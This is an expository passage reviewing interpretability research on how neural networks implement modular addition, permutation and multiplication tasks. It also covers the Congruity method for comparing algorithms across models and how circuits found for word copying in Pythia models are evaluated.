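The theorem concerns idealized logits, so the case for the plan also depends on experiments. McCracken and colleagues trained Clock and Pizza transformers, along with networks with neuron layers but no attention, using one to four layers and many training settings. In all three types, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the dial's size. Replacing the neurons with waves fitted to them didn't reduce accuracy over a wide range of settings. In the first layer, the best fit was usually a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$. In later layers of transformers, many neurons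 also needed a wave in $a+b$, which is what a Clock would compute.

Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a similar division of work in the language model Llama, where some neurons in an addition module specialize in the remainder after division by 2 and others in the remainder after division by 5. The same neurons fire in very similar patterns on different tasks, such as working out which month comes sixteen months after August. This suggests that toy networks aren't the only ones that use remainders.

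### Whether the template could fail to fit

McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to use the exact theorem. The networks did prefer frequencies that divide the dial evenly, but they often learned only one such frequency, alongside others that don't divide it evenly. So the team widened the plan to cover these results. That is reasonable, but it raises the question of what result would count against the wider plan.

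If the neurons are waves, the claim about approximate cosets is unlikely to be false, because a single wave rises and falls once around its circle, so the numbers for which it is positive always form an unbroken run around the circle. The claim that the neurons are waves could more easily be false. It would be false of a network that had memorized every sum, with a separate neuron for each pair of numbers. The plan is therefore more informative than "the part of the network that adds", though it was never meant to distinguish the Clock from the Pizza.

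The claim about the number of frequencies could also fail. Some networks have no learned embedding and receive each number as a one-hot input, a list of $n$ entries with a 1 in the number's own place and zeros elsewhere. With a single layer of neurons, these networks learn roughly $n/2$ frequencies. For $n = 59$, that is 29, compared with the three to seven that earlier researchers reported in networks with learned embeddings. Giving the one-hot network a learned embedding or a second layer removes most of the frequencies.

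These networks fit the claim about waves but not the claim about logarithmic growth. McCracken and colleagues limit their prediction about frequencies to networks with learned embeddings or more than one layer, which treats one-hot networks as an exception. But they also describe all the earlier interpretations, including studies of one-hot networks, as consistent with their plan. These positions are hard to reconcile, because if logarithmic growth is part of the plan, these networks run something else, and if it isn't, the plan covers them but no longer includes its most precise prediction. McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why the change happens, and ask whether the networks might be learning something significantly different that everyone has missed.

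Patching would test the plan more directly. Suppose a network adds on the 91-position dial using the exact theorem. For 58 + 43, the remainders after division by 7 and 13 are 3 and 10. For 15 + 5, they are 6 and 7. Copying only the neurons that handle division by 7 from the second run into the first would change the first run's remainders to 6 and 10, so the network should output 62, which is the answer to neither sum. If a Clock and a Pizza both pass tests like this, they share an algorithm whose intermediate variables are the positions of the sum on each circle. These variables would have the same role as the waiting line in breadth-first search. The description would still not specify whether a network finds those positions by multiplying or by averaging.

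### Discs and doughnuts

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, a team that overlaps heavily with McCracken's, go further, arguing that trained Clock networks mostly average their inputs, as Pizza networks do. On this view, the two circuits differ little even in how they carry out a shared abstract plan.

They start from the finding that first-layer neurons respond to a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$. Before ReLU, such a neuron's total is

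$$\cos(\alpha + \phi) + \cos(\beta + \psi),$$

where $\phi$ and $\psi$ are its phases, which set where on the circle it responds most strongly to each input. If the two phases are equal, this can be rewritten as

$$(\cos\alpha + \cos\beta)\cos\phi - (\sin\alpha + \sin\beta)\sin\phi.$$

The quantities in brackets are the coordinates of the Pizza's arrow. A group of 100 neurons with the same frequency then carries only those two numbers, which fill a disc when plotted for every pair of inputs. If the phases differ, the group carries four numbers, the two coordinates of each input. The group's activity then forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut, because each input is a position on a circle and a pair of such positions is a point on a torus.

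The team's theorem states that, under certain assumptions about the phases, these are the only two possibilities for a layer of such neurons. An ideal Clock would instead produce a circle, because all pairs with the same sum would land on the same point. Neurons of this form can't produce that circle, because no weighted sum of the four coordinates gives $\cos(\alpha+\beta)$.

Most of the theorem is algebra, so its conclusion is only as reliable as its assumption about the neurons. It also divides networks more sharply than they differ in practice. Any mismatch in the phases technically produces a torus, but a slight mismatch produces one so flat that it's almost a disc. It's more useful to ask how close trained networks come to either shape.

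To find out, the team compared the two transformers with two networks without attention, MLP-Add and MLP-Concat. MLP-Add adds the embeddings before passing them to the neurons, so it should produce a disc. MLP-Concat joins them end to end and should produce a torus.

One test used principal components, the directions in which a set of points varies most. For a group of neurons in the original study's Clock network, two components accounted for more than 99% of the variation, as they did for the Pizza network and MLP-Add. MLP-Concat needed four components, each accounting for about 25%. An ideal Clock would also need only two, because its points would lie on a circle, but the Clock network's points filled a disc. Its neurons were also most active when the two inputs were close together on the circle, which Zhong's team had treated as the mark of a Pizza.

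The other test used Betti numbers, which count a shape's separate pieces, loops and enclosed spaces. A disc has Betti numbers (1, 0, 0), a circle (1, 1, 0) and a torus (1, 2, 1). The test covered 100 trained networks of each kind at each of three depths. In the first layer, both transformers and MLP-Add mostly had discs, while MLP-Concat had tori. Later layers moved toward a circle. The first-layer results are good evidence against the ideal Clock, which would have a circle there. But the test is coarse, since any solid blob has the same Betti numbers as a disc.

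### How similar the two transformers are

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also compared whole populations of networks. For each neuron they recorded the pair of inputs that activated it most, and in a second version the center of its activity. They then measured how far apart these distributions were for each pair of architectures. Zero means identical, and larger numbers mean less alike. The appendix of the December 2025 preprint gives these distances:

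| Architectures compared | Strongest activation | Center of activity |
|---|---|---|
| Constant attention (Pizza) and learned attention (Clock) | 0.034 | 0.021 |
| Constant attention and MLP-Add | 0.097 | 0.058 |
| Learned attention and MLP-Add | 0.124 | 0.069 |
| Constant attention and MLP-Concat | 0.199 | 0.213 |
| Learned attention and MLP-Concat | 0.172 | 0.195 |
| MLP-Add and MLP-Concat | 0.289 | 0.261 |

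The preprint's main text gives slightly smaller distances for the two transformers, 0.0237 and 0.0181. With either set of figures, the transformers are closer to each other than to anything else. The difference between them is still statistically significant, which isn't surprising because each comparison uses 20,000 sampled points, and samples that large can reveal very small differences. Some of the difference could also come from training, since the team used different learning rates and weight penalties for them.

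The preprint is inconsistent about how many networks these numbers are based on. Its main text describes 703 networks drawn from the four architectures, while two appendices describe 703 of each, or 2,812 in all. The larger number is more likely, because the preprint refers elsewhere to thousands of trained networks.

A more serious problem is that the result depends on the measure. The distance between the two transformers is 0.775 on gradient symmetricity, which the team classifies as a very strong difference, but 0.21 on distance irrelevance. The team computed gradient symmetricity over every combination of inputs and answers, whereas Zhong's team sampled 100, so the difference isn't due to a small sample. They are right that neither measure separates every Clock from every Pizza, and that learned-attention networks vary a great deal. But their claim that the transformers are very close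 on all metrics is inconsistent with the 0.775 distance.

They also conclude from these measures that both transformers are far from adding vectors. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the main text, where they group the transformers with MLP-Add and identify the disc with vector addition.

A likely explanation is that a trained Clock is mostly a Pizza with some multiplication mixed in. The team reports that in learned-attention networks a few first-layer neurons respond partly to $a+b$, as a Clock's would, and describes attention as a weak way of combining the inputs. Even a weak signal could matter when the inputs are opposite, because the Pizza's arrow has almost no length there and can't mask it. That might be why the Clock in Zhong's experiment had no blind spot when it was left with a single circle. Nobody appears to have tested this. One test would be to delete the part of each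 neuron's response that depends on $a+b$, leave one circle in the embedding, and check whether the blind spot appears.

### Two arguments for one algorithm

The two papers both conclude that the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm, but for different reasons. McCracken and colleagues accept that the circuits differ but argue that the difference disappears under a coarser description. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that trained networks never had the difference that Zhong's team described. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a workshop abstract by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, makes both arguments. It describes the Clock and the Pizza as instances of one mechanism and also reports that both architectures contain both patterns, with Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like ones later.

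The arguments are separate because different evidence would refute them. Training a network whose first layer formed a bare circle would disprove the claim that Clocks don't occur in practice, but that network could still follow the abstract plan. The plan would be wrong if a network's frequencies didn't combine as it predicts, even if every first layer were a disc.

The geometric argument also turns into the other kind when it reaches MLP-Concat. A torus and a disc really are different shapes, and the networks that produce them carry different information. To bring them together, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that the disc is a flattened torus, and propose that all four architectures approximate a single map. If the two inputs sit at $(p, q)$ and $(s, t)$ on their circles, the map turns that point of the torus into a point on one circle:

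$$(p, q, s, t) \mapsto (ps - qt,\; pt + qs).$$

The coordinates are cosines and sines, so the map consists of the formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum, which are modular addition written in coordinates. Any network that starts with numbers on a circle and ends with the right answer on a circle will approximate this map, whatever happens in between. This part of the argument is close to the claim that the networks share an algorithm because they compute the same function.

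The description can still help predict how networks fail. *Attacking the Representation Manifold* uses the torus-to-circle map to predict that the most efficient ways to fool a network will target the frequencies it uses, and its experiments confirm this. The result supports the claim that networks rely on these circles, but Clock and Pizza circuits would both rely on them.

Whether Clock and Pizza networks run one algorithm depends on which variables the description includes. If it includes only the frequencies and the position of the sum on each circle, there is good evidence that they do. If it also includes how a network computes that position, the two transformers seem to differ in degree, with constant attention giving an almost pure Pizza and learned attention adding some multiplication. These transformers may not learn the ideal Clock, which would use multiplication alone.

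### Combining shuffles

A similar dispute arose over networks that combine elements of other groups, such as shuffles of five objects. In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed a general algorithm that extends the Clock. The network represents each element as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and picks the element whose matrix best fits the product. For numbers on a dial, the matrices are rotations, and multiplying them adds their angles.

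In 2024, Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied networks trained in the same way on shuffles of five and six objects, and concluded that they use cosets instead. For example, 24 of the 120 shuffles of five objects move the first object to third place, and these form a coset. If the first shuffle is one of them and the second shuffle moves whatever is in third place to fifth, the combined shuffle moves the first object to fifth place, which narrows the answer to 24 possibilities. Following the other objects in the same way leaves only one.

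The two accounts may be closer than McCracken and colleagues suggest when they treat this result as a refutation of the matrix account. The simplest matrix for a shuffle has a row and a column for each place, with a 1 where the object in the column's place moves to the row's place and zeros elsewhere. The entry in row three, column one is 1 exactly when the first object goes to third place, which is the condition for the shuffle to belong to the coset above. Multiplying two such matrices gives all 25 facts of this kind about the combined shuffle at once. The accounts could therefore describe one procedure at two levels of detail, but whether they do in a given network depends on whether it represents whole matrices or only a few of these facts. Wilson Wu and colleagues also took up the problem in a 2024 paper that sought a unified understanding of these networks.

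The coset account fits well with approximate cosets, and McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on any group will use either cosets or approximate cosets. They had tested only modular addition and relied on Stander's team for permutations, so most groups remained untested. *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary $p$ groups reveals algorithmic structure* (McCracken, Hilgert and colleagues, 2026) examines one family of these, in which the task amounts to adding several pairs of numbers at once, all modulo the same prime. It reports that networks learn a multidimensional version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

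### Turning multiplication into addition

Earlier researchers found that networks trained on modular multiplication use all frequencies, while networks trained on modular addition use only a few. This suggested that multiplication needed a different algorithm, but *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) argues that the difference came from listing the numbers in the wrong order.

For example, on a dial with 13 positions, the powers of 2 go through every number except zero: 1, 2, 4, 8, 3, 6, 12, 11, 9, 5, 10, 7, and then back to 1. A number's place in this list, counting from 0, is its discrete logarithm. The discrete logarithm of 9 is 8, because $2^8$ is 9 on this dial, and the discrete logarithm of 12 is 6. To multiply 9 by 12, you add their logarithms on a twelve-hour dial, where 8 + 6 = 2, and look up the number whose logarithm is 2, which is 4. This matches the ordinary product, 108,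 which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 13.

Nguyen trained a one-layer transformer to multiply modulo 113. With the numbers in their usual order, the embeddings spread their strength almost evenly over all frequencies. With the numbers ordered as successive powers of 3, four frequencies stood out, and an index of concentration, which runs from 0 for an even spread to 1 for the most uneven, rose from 0.07 to 0.58. The number of neurons with more than 85% of their strength at a single frequency rose from 0 to 496 out of 512.

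Mathematics fixes this order of the inputs, apart from the choice of which number to take powers of, and a different choice only reorders the frequencies. If the researcher could choose any order, reordering inputs until a pattern appeared would be suspicious, for the same reason that an unrestricted abstraction map can fit any algorithm. The result also held for ten prime moduli between 59 and 113.

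The evidence that the network is a Clock is weaker. A few strong frequencies in the embeddings would fit a Pizza equally well. Nguyen also shows neurons whose activity forms diagonal stripes when both inputs are in label order, which suggests they respond to the sum of the labels. This is better evidence for a Clock, because neurons that add a wave in one input to a wave in the other would produce a grid of spots. But Nguyen reports no interventions, and for the 113-position dial, about 20% of the training runs from different random starting points did not show the mechanism.

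If this account is right, whether the multiplying network runs the same algorithm as an adding one depends on whether the description includes the embedding. After the embedding, both networks add positions on a circle. But the multiplying network's embedding has an extra step, because it must map each nonzero number to its discrete logarithm. For multiplication modulo 113, this takes a table of only 112 entries, so the network can look up each logarithm instead of computing it.

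## Comparing two models without naming their algorithm

McCracken and colleagues had to write down an abstract plan for modular addition before they could check whether the Clock and the Pizza both follow it. Nobody has such a plan for most of what language models do. Sun and Toneva therefore try to tell whether two models run the same algorithm without first working out what it is. They consider two algorithms, each at a stated level of description, equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. If a small model and a large one shared an algorithm, researchers could study the small one and apply what they learned to the large one.

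### Algorithms as sets of networks

A network implements an algorithm if the algorithm correctly describes it under some permitted abstraction map. Sun and Toneva measure the distance between two implementations with the same architecture by comparing their activations on the task's inputs. You can picture an algorithm as a set of points, one for each implementation.

Suppose the points lie on a line. Algorithm A has implementations at 0, 1 and 2, and algorithm B has them at 1, 2 and 6. To get the *Hausdorff distance* between the sets, measure how far each point is from the nearest point of the other set, and take the largest result. Every point of A is within 1 of a point of B. But B's point at 6 is 4 away from the nearest point of A, so the Hausdorff distance is 4. For finite sets $S$ and $T$,

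$$d_H(S,T) = \max\Big(\max_{s \in S}\min_{t \in T} d(s,t),\; \max_{t \in T}\min_{s \in S} d(s,t)\Big).$$

This is Sun and Toneva's measure of interpretive equivalence. The distance is zero if the two sets coincide, and two algorithms are approximately equivalent if the distance is below a chosen cutoff.

A and B share points 1 and 2, which stand for networks that both algorithms describe correctly, like the XOR network that passed the tests for two algorithms. A and B still aren't equivalent, because B also has an implementation unlike any of A's. The measure can also separate a coarse description from a finer one. Every network that runs the tree algorithm for hierarchical equality also implements the 81-row table, but if you permit only rotations, some networks implement the table without running the tree.

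*Interpretive compression* is the diameter of a single set, the largest distance between any two of its points. It is 2 for A and 5 for B. If you describe a network by its complete circuit and allow only one abstraction map, the set has one point and the compression is zero. A description of only the inputs and outputs covers every network that gets the answers right, so its compression is as large as possible.

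### The Congruity procedure

Nobody can list all of an algorithm's implementations, so Sun and Toneva sample them. Their procedure, Congruity, takes two models and works like this:

1. In each model, find components that make no difference to the task, and alter some of them. Each altered copy should still run the original's algorithm, so it counts as another implementation.
2. Take two variants of the first model and one of the second. Run all three on the same inputs and record their activations.
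3. Pick one of the first model's variants. Score 1 if it is at least as close to its sibling as to the second model's variant, and 0 if it isn't.
4. Do the same with the two models' roles reversed.
5. Repeat with new variants and average the scores.

In their slides, Sun and Toneva give the intuition that if two models share an algorithm, suitable changes to one can make it look like the other.

To measure closeness, join the activations from all of a network's layers into one long list for each input. If $H_1$ and $H_2$ are these lists for two networks, the distance between them is

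$$d_{\text{repr}} = \max\Big(\min_{A}\|AH_1 - H_2\|,\; \min_{B}\|H_1 - BH_2\|\Big),$$

where $A$ and $B$ are linear maps that can rotate or shrink the activations but never stretch them. Some limit of this kind is necessary. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, stores 768 numbers at each position in each layer. With one position from each of 200 sentences, an unlimited linear map could usually match two sets of activations exactly, whatever the networks were doing.

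The ban on stretching has a drawback, though. Doubling every ReLU neuron's activation and halving its outgoing weights doesn't affect how a network works, but turning the original activations into the doubled ones requires stretching, so the distance is greater than zero if $H_1$ and $H_2$ include those neurons.

Let $p_1$ be the average score when two variants come from the first model, and $p_2$ the average when two come from the second. Then

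$$\text{Congruity} = 1 - |p_1 + p_2 - 1|.$$

If the two families of variants are indistinguishable, a variant is equally likely to be closer to its sibling or to the other family, so both averages are 1/2 and the congruity is 1. If every variant is closer to its sibling, both averages are 1 and the congruity is 0.

The formula can also give a congruity of 1 for families that are easy to tell apart. Suppose the first model's variants are all near 0 on a line, while the second model has one variant at −10 and one at 10. The first model's variants are always closer to each other than to the second model's, so $p_1 = 1$. The second model's variants are 20 apart but only about 10 from the first model's, so $p_2 = 0$. The congruity is therefore 1. Reporting $p_1$ and $p_2$ separately would reveal such cases.

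### Six ways to check a list

To test Congruity, Sun and Toneva first tried it on networks whose algorithms they had chosen. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. In a three-number version, (3, 1, 2) passes and (1, 2, 2) fails.

They wrote six methods by hand. Four begin by sorting the list. One of these then checks that neighbouring numbers all differ by the same amount, and another checks that the sorted list alternates between odd and even. The remaining two methods rely on counting, because ten numbers from 1 to 10 with no repeats must include them all. One replaces each number with a count of how many numbers in the list are smaller, and checks whether any two counts match. (Taken literally, the equal-differences method also accepts ten 7s, since all the differences are zero. Only ten of the ten billion possible lists have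 this problem, so it would hardly affect the network's accuracy.)

Sun and Toneva wrote the methods in RASP, a small programming language whose programs convert directly into transformers. For each method, they trained 100 more transformers with different weights and sizes, from two to six layers. They used a technique from *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024). A researcher first decides which parts of the new network will stand for which variables of the original, then makes the same interchange interventions on both and trains the new network until the effects match. She also intervenes on the parts that don't stand for any variable, to discourage the network from using them to compute its answer. All 600 networks were more than 96% accurate.

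Networks that used the same method had high congruity. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting methods. This is good evidence that congruity can distinguish some algorithms when the networks give nearly identical answers.

If $p_1 + p_2$ is above 1, as it is when variants tend to be closer to their own family, an average of 0.43 means that variants were closer to their own family in about 79% of comparisons. It does not mean "43% the same algorithm". Indistinguishable families would give 50%, and an average of 0.01 corresponds to 99.5%. Sun and Toneva describe the 0.43 as the average over a four-by-four square of comparisons. If that includes each method's comparison with itself, and those scored close to 1, the average between *different* sorting methods was only about 0.24.

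The sorting methods probably get intermediate scores because they share an intermediate variable, the sorted list, but use it differently. They count as one algorithm if the description includes only the sorted list and the answer, and as four if it also includes the final check. Congruity doesn't determine which description to use. It joins the activations from all the layers, so the score presumably depends on how much of the network does the sorting. Two methods that share a five-layer sort and differ in a one-layer check might score higher than two that share a one-layer sort, even if both pairs use the same two checks.

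The score also depends on how much the variants vary. Suppose one family occupies the line from 0 to 0.1 and the other from 1 to 1.1. You can always tell them apart, so the congruity is 0. If the families instead run from 0 to 10 and from 1 to 11, the congruity is close to 1, although the shift between them is still 1. Sun and Toneva suggest using congruity as a graded measure of how broadly two algorithms differ. That's reasonable for ranking pairs from one experiment, where the variants come from the same process, but it's much less clear whether a score of 0.4 means the same thing in different experiments.

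### GPT-2 and Pythia

Nobody chooses the algorithms a language model learns, so for the next test Sun and Toneva needed models that other researchers had already analyzed. They compared GPT-2 with Pythia on indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence with the correct one of two names.

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) had studied this task in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In their account, some attention heads detect a repeated name, others pass this information on, and "name-mover" heads then copy the other name to the output. "Copy-suppression" heads also lower the score of repeated words that the model already predicts, which hurts performance in GPT-2 because it lowers the score of the correct name, but helps in Pythia because it lowers the score of the wrong one. The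 procedure stayed much the same throughout training, even though other heads took over the roles of earlier ones.

Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside the circuit with those heads' outputs on a sentence with the names swapped. They compared activations on 200 sentences. The average congruity was 0.13 between the GPT-2 and Pythia families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Two cross-family pairs had higher congruity than the others. These were Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva don't know why, but suggest that the models' name-mover heads might be similar in some subtle way.

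These results match earlier findings, but the match is weaker confirmation than the test with six known methods, because someone had to judge which differences count. Copy-suppression heads seem to do the same thing in GPT-2 and Pythia but have opposite effects on the answer, and Sun and Toneva treat the two families as using different algorithms. Tigges and colleagues found duplicate-token heads in the circuits of the larger Pythia models but not in Pythia-160M's, yet Sun and Toneva treat all the Pythia models as using the same algorithm. They conclude that interpreting Pythia-160M is enough to understand how Pythia-2.8B does this task, but someone who interpreted only the smaller model would miss the duplicate-token heads.

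Congruity could also reflect whether two models belong to the same family, rather than whether they use the same algorithm. The Pythia models share an architecture and training data, so their activations might be similar for reasons unrelated to how they handle names. A good control would be a task that GPT-2 and Pythia do in the same way. One candidate is completing "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, since Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia uses kinds of heads that researchers had already linked to this task in other models. If GPT-2 and Pythia still had low congruity on this task, the score would mostly reflect family.

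The high scores within families are puzzling too. A patched variant has the same weights as its sibling, so you'd expect the two to be closer to each other than to a separately trained model. That would give a congruity near 0 for any two different models. Perhaps the patches changed the activations a lot, or one model's variants were spread out around another's, like the points at −10 and 10. The averages might also include comparisons of each model with itself.

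### Predicting punctuation and naming parts of speech

Researchers can also use congruity to compare two tasks within one model. There is other evidence that models reuse procedures across tasks. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found that GPT-2 medium's circuit for indirect object identification shares 78% of its most important heads with its circuit for a task about colored objects. Both procedures detect duplication and use it to direct later heads' attention toward or away from certain tokens.

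Sun and Toneva asked whether GPT-2 predicts some words or punctuation marks the same way it identifies parts of speech. In the part-of-speech task, the model gets examples such as "tree:noun" and "run:verb" and has to label a new word. For next-token prediction, the model's ordinary task of guessing the next piece of text, they used 100 sentences from the web.

The average congruity with the part-of-speech task was 0.48 over all tokens. Articles and prepositions did not differ from this average. Sentence-ending punctuation scored significantly higher, as did closing brackets and quotation marks, both with medium effect sizes. Opening brackets and punctuation in general showed only small effects. Sun and Toneva think this is because closing a sentence or a bracket depends mainly on grammar, while choosing a preposition or placing a comma depends more on meaning.

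That explanation is plausible, but these tokens differ in other ways, such as how predictable they are. The theory behind Congruity also assumes that the two models do the same task and give similar outputs. A model that predicts a full stop and one that answers "adjective" do neither, so here the score is at most a sign that the two processes have something in common.

### What the bounds establish

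Sun and Toneva also try to prove that similar activations go with equivalent algorithms. Their upper bound on the distance between algorithms $A_1$ and $A_2$ is

$$d_{\text{interp}}(A_1, A_2) \le \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + 2\omega + d_{\text{repr}} + \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta,$$

where $d_{\text{interp}}$ is the Hausdorff distance between their sets of implementations, and $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are their compressions. The other terms are errors. $\Delta$ is a limit on how much the models' outputs differ. $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ measure how badly a linear map predicts each model's outputs from any one of its layers, or the layer from the outputs. $\omega$ measures how much of the circuit's activity is missing from the layer activations. In words, two algorithms must be close if their compressions are small, the errors are small, and the models have similar activations.

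Greater compression makes similar activations less informative. In the toy example, A's point at 0 and B's point at 1 are only 1 apart, but a bound on the distance between the whole sets must also allow for how far the other points might be from these two. Adding the compressions, 2 and 5, to that distance gives a bound of 2 + 5 + 1 = 8, although the true distance is 4. If the compressions were 50 each, the bound would be 101, and increasing the distance between the two chosen points from 1 to 5 would only raise it to 105. A coarse algorithm leaves most of a network unspecified, so you can learn little from one close pair of networks about the others that could run the same algorithms.

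The lower bound is

$$d_{\text{interp}}(A_1, A_2) \ge \frac{d_{\text{repr}} - (\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta)}{L + 1},$$

where $L$ limits how much a change in the circuit can be magnified in the layer activations. This is supposed to mean that models with sufficiently different activations can't have equivalent algorithms. But one of Sun and Toneva's own lemmas implies that, under their assumptions, $d_{\text{repr}}$ is never more than $\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta$. To see why, map the first model's layers to its outputs, which are close to the second model's outputs, and then map those back to the second model's layers. The top of the fraction is therefore never positive. Since a distance can't be negative anyway, the lower bound rules nothing out.

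The problem is that $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ can only be small if you can roughly reconstruct every layer from the outputs alone. In the permutation task, the output mostly distinguishes yes from no, so you couldn't use it to reconstruct a layer that holds the sorted list. Requiring small errors would therefore exclude the intermediate values that make one algorithm different from another, while allowing large errors would make the upper bound too loose to be useful.

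Another result is meant to connect the theory to Congruity. Let $p$ be the probability that a variant of the first model is closer to its sibling than to a variant of the second, and write $d_{\text{within}}$ and $d_{\text{across}}$ for those two distances. The result is that, for any positive $\varepsilon$,

$$p \ge 1 - \Pr[d_{\text{within}} > \kappa_1 + \varepsilon] - \Pr[d_{\text{across}} < d_{\text{interp}} - \varepsilon].$$

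This can't be right for every $\varepsilon$, because a large enough $\varepsilon$ makes both probabilities on the right as small as you like. Then $p$ would be 1 even when you compare an algorithm with itself, where symmetry makes it 1/2. The argument works if $2\varepsilon \le d_{\text{interp}} - \kappa_1$, but then it guarantees something only when the distance between the algorithms is greater than the first one's compression. So the case for Congruity rests mainly on the experiments, especially on the six known methods.

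### Linear maps, circuits and the choice of variants

Comparing networks with linear maps can fail to detect a variable they share. For example, one network might represent the hours of a twelve-hour dial as points on a circle, using two numbers, while another uses twelve neurons, one for each hour. Each representation determines the hour exactly. A linear map can turn the twelve numbers into the two, but not the reverse, because its outputs from two numbers all lie in a plane and the twelve-neuron patterns do not. The distance between the networks is therefore greater than zero. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that linear maps may be poorly suited to curved representations, and their framework allows more flexible comparisons. But with enough flexibility, any two networks that retain the same information about their inputs would match.

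The procedure requires only a list of components that make no difference to the task, not a complete circuit. The list is much easier to get because researchers can test components one at a time. But if either of two components can take over when the other fails, each can seem unimportant when tested alone. Altering both would then damage the model, and the altered model would no longer implement the original's algorithm. Researchers can catch many of these cases by checking that every variant still does the task.

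Ten variants per language model is also a small sample. Sun and Toneva prove a result about how many variants you need to estimate an algorithm's compression. Suppose the algorithm's implementations fall into 100 small regions, and each new variant is equally likely to land in any of them. By their formula, you would need about 760 variants to be 95% sure that your estimate is accurate to within the width of a region.

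Since Congruity compares activations on chosen inputs, it can't detect a mechanism that those inputs don't trigger. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to similarity measures based on behavior. It proposes comparing weights instead, with a measure that ignores differences that cancel out, such as doubling some weights and halving others. But the measure only covers a class of networks the paper calls tensor-based models, and is designed to detect whether two components compute the same function. To find a difference in algorithm between two networks with the same outputs, you would still have to decide which parts to compare.

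Congruity requires a similar decision in its first step, where it is easy to overlook. Sun and Toneva write that the level of description depends wholly on the interventions that produce the variants. For example, if you make variants of a Pizza network by altering only neurons outside its circuit, every variant still averages its inputs, so a network that multiplies them would probably look different. If you also include networks retrained to find the sum's position on each circle by any method, the Pizza's family will contain some that multiply and the Clock's will contain some that average. The two families might then be impossible to tell apart.

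## Different circuits for one task inside a single model

Sun and Toneva treat each model as having one way of doing a task, but a search for circuits can return several for the same task in the same model. In tiny networks, Méloux and colleagues found dozens of circuits that compute XOR perfectly. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe two subgraphs for indirect object identification that both get every sentence right, although they overlap by only 4.1%. They argue that researchers often tacitly assume each function has one privileged mechanism. The model may have several ways of doing the task, or the search may have found several parts of one mechanism, each sufficient on its own.

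### Copying rare and common words

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, asked whether language models use different circuits to copy rare words and common words. Each prompt has six words, then ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again. The model has to continue with the sixth word, and this rule is the same for rare and common words. For example, after "river chair moon glass door lamp", ten other words, and "river chair moon glass door", the answer is "lamp".

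They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training text of the Pythia models, and matched the bands for word length. A fifth, control condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to frequency. For each condition, they ran three circuit searches, each with a fresh sample of words, in each of five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

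The search program ACDC treats a network as a graph whose edges carry one component's output to a later component. It replaces the value an edge carries with the value from a corrupted prompt, in which random words replace the five repeated words. If the model's output barely changes, ACDC discards the edge. In Pythia-1.4b, the largest model, ACDC keeps about 2.8% of the 80,581 edges.

The circuits looked specialized by word frequency. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were bigger than circuits for common ones, with 3.2% of the edges against 2.5% in Pythia-1.4b. Circuits from the same frequency band also overlapped more than circuits from different bands. In Pythia-1.4b, the number of edges two circuits shared, divided by the number that appeared in either, averaged 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. This difference is statistically reliable, as in the other four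 models, but very small. Most of the variation between circuits has nothing to do with word frequency, since even two searches on words from the same band returned circuits that shared well under half of their combined edges.

Makou and colleagues tested whether the differences matter with a transfer test, running circuits found under one condition on inputs from another. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits averaged 88% accuracy on their own condition and 86% on the others, and the gap was similar in the other models. Circuits from repeated searches on one band did about equally well on each other's test prompts.

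The averages hide an asymmetry in Pythia-1.4b. Circuits from the two rarer bands were 92% accurate on the two more common ones, but circuits from the more common bands were only 72% accurate on the rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size, because the larger circuits contain most of the edges in the smaller ones. That's plausible, but such a large drop means the circuits in the largest model aren't fully interchangeable. Even so, a small circuit could run the same procedure as a large one and be less reliable on harder inputs.

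### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

Testing a circuit also requires deciding which edges to leave intact. *Edge-level evaluation* keeps only the edges that the search selected and corrupts all the others. *Source-level evaluation* keeps every edge that leaves a component if the search selected at least one of them. According to Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies use source-level evaluation or something similar.

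Suppose a component P sends a signal to three later components, Q, R and S. Each of the three that receives the signal adds one point to the right word's score, and the model answers correctly if the score is at least 2. The full model scores 3, so it can lose any one of P's three edges, but not two. One search might discard the edge from P to S, while another discards the edge from P to R. (Assume that every circuit keeps the edges from Q, R and S to the output, because they also carry other information that the task needs.)

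| Edges kept from P | Edge-level score | Source-level score |
|---|---|---|
| To Q and R | 2, correct | 3, correct |
| To Q and S | 2, correct | 3, correct |
| To Q only, which both circuits share | 1, wrong | 3, correct |

Source-level evaluation puts P's missing edges back, so the last circuit's score includes the effect of edges it doesn't contain. The effect is larger in Pythia-1.4b. The edges that ACDC selected in all five conditions, which Makou and colleagues call the universal core, are about 12% accurate at edge level and about 97% accurate at source level. This gap of 85 percentage points is the largest they found, compared with 22 points in the 70-million-parameter model. The gap is probably wider in the largest model because ACDC keeps a much smaller share of its edges, which leaves more for source-level evaluation to restore.

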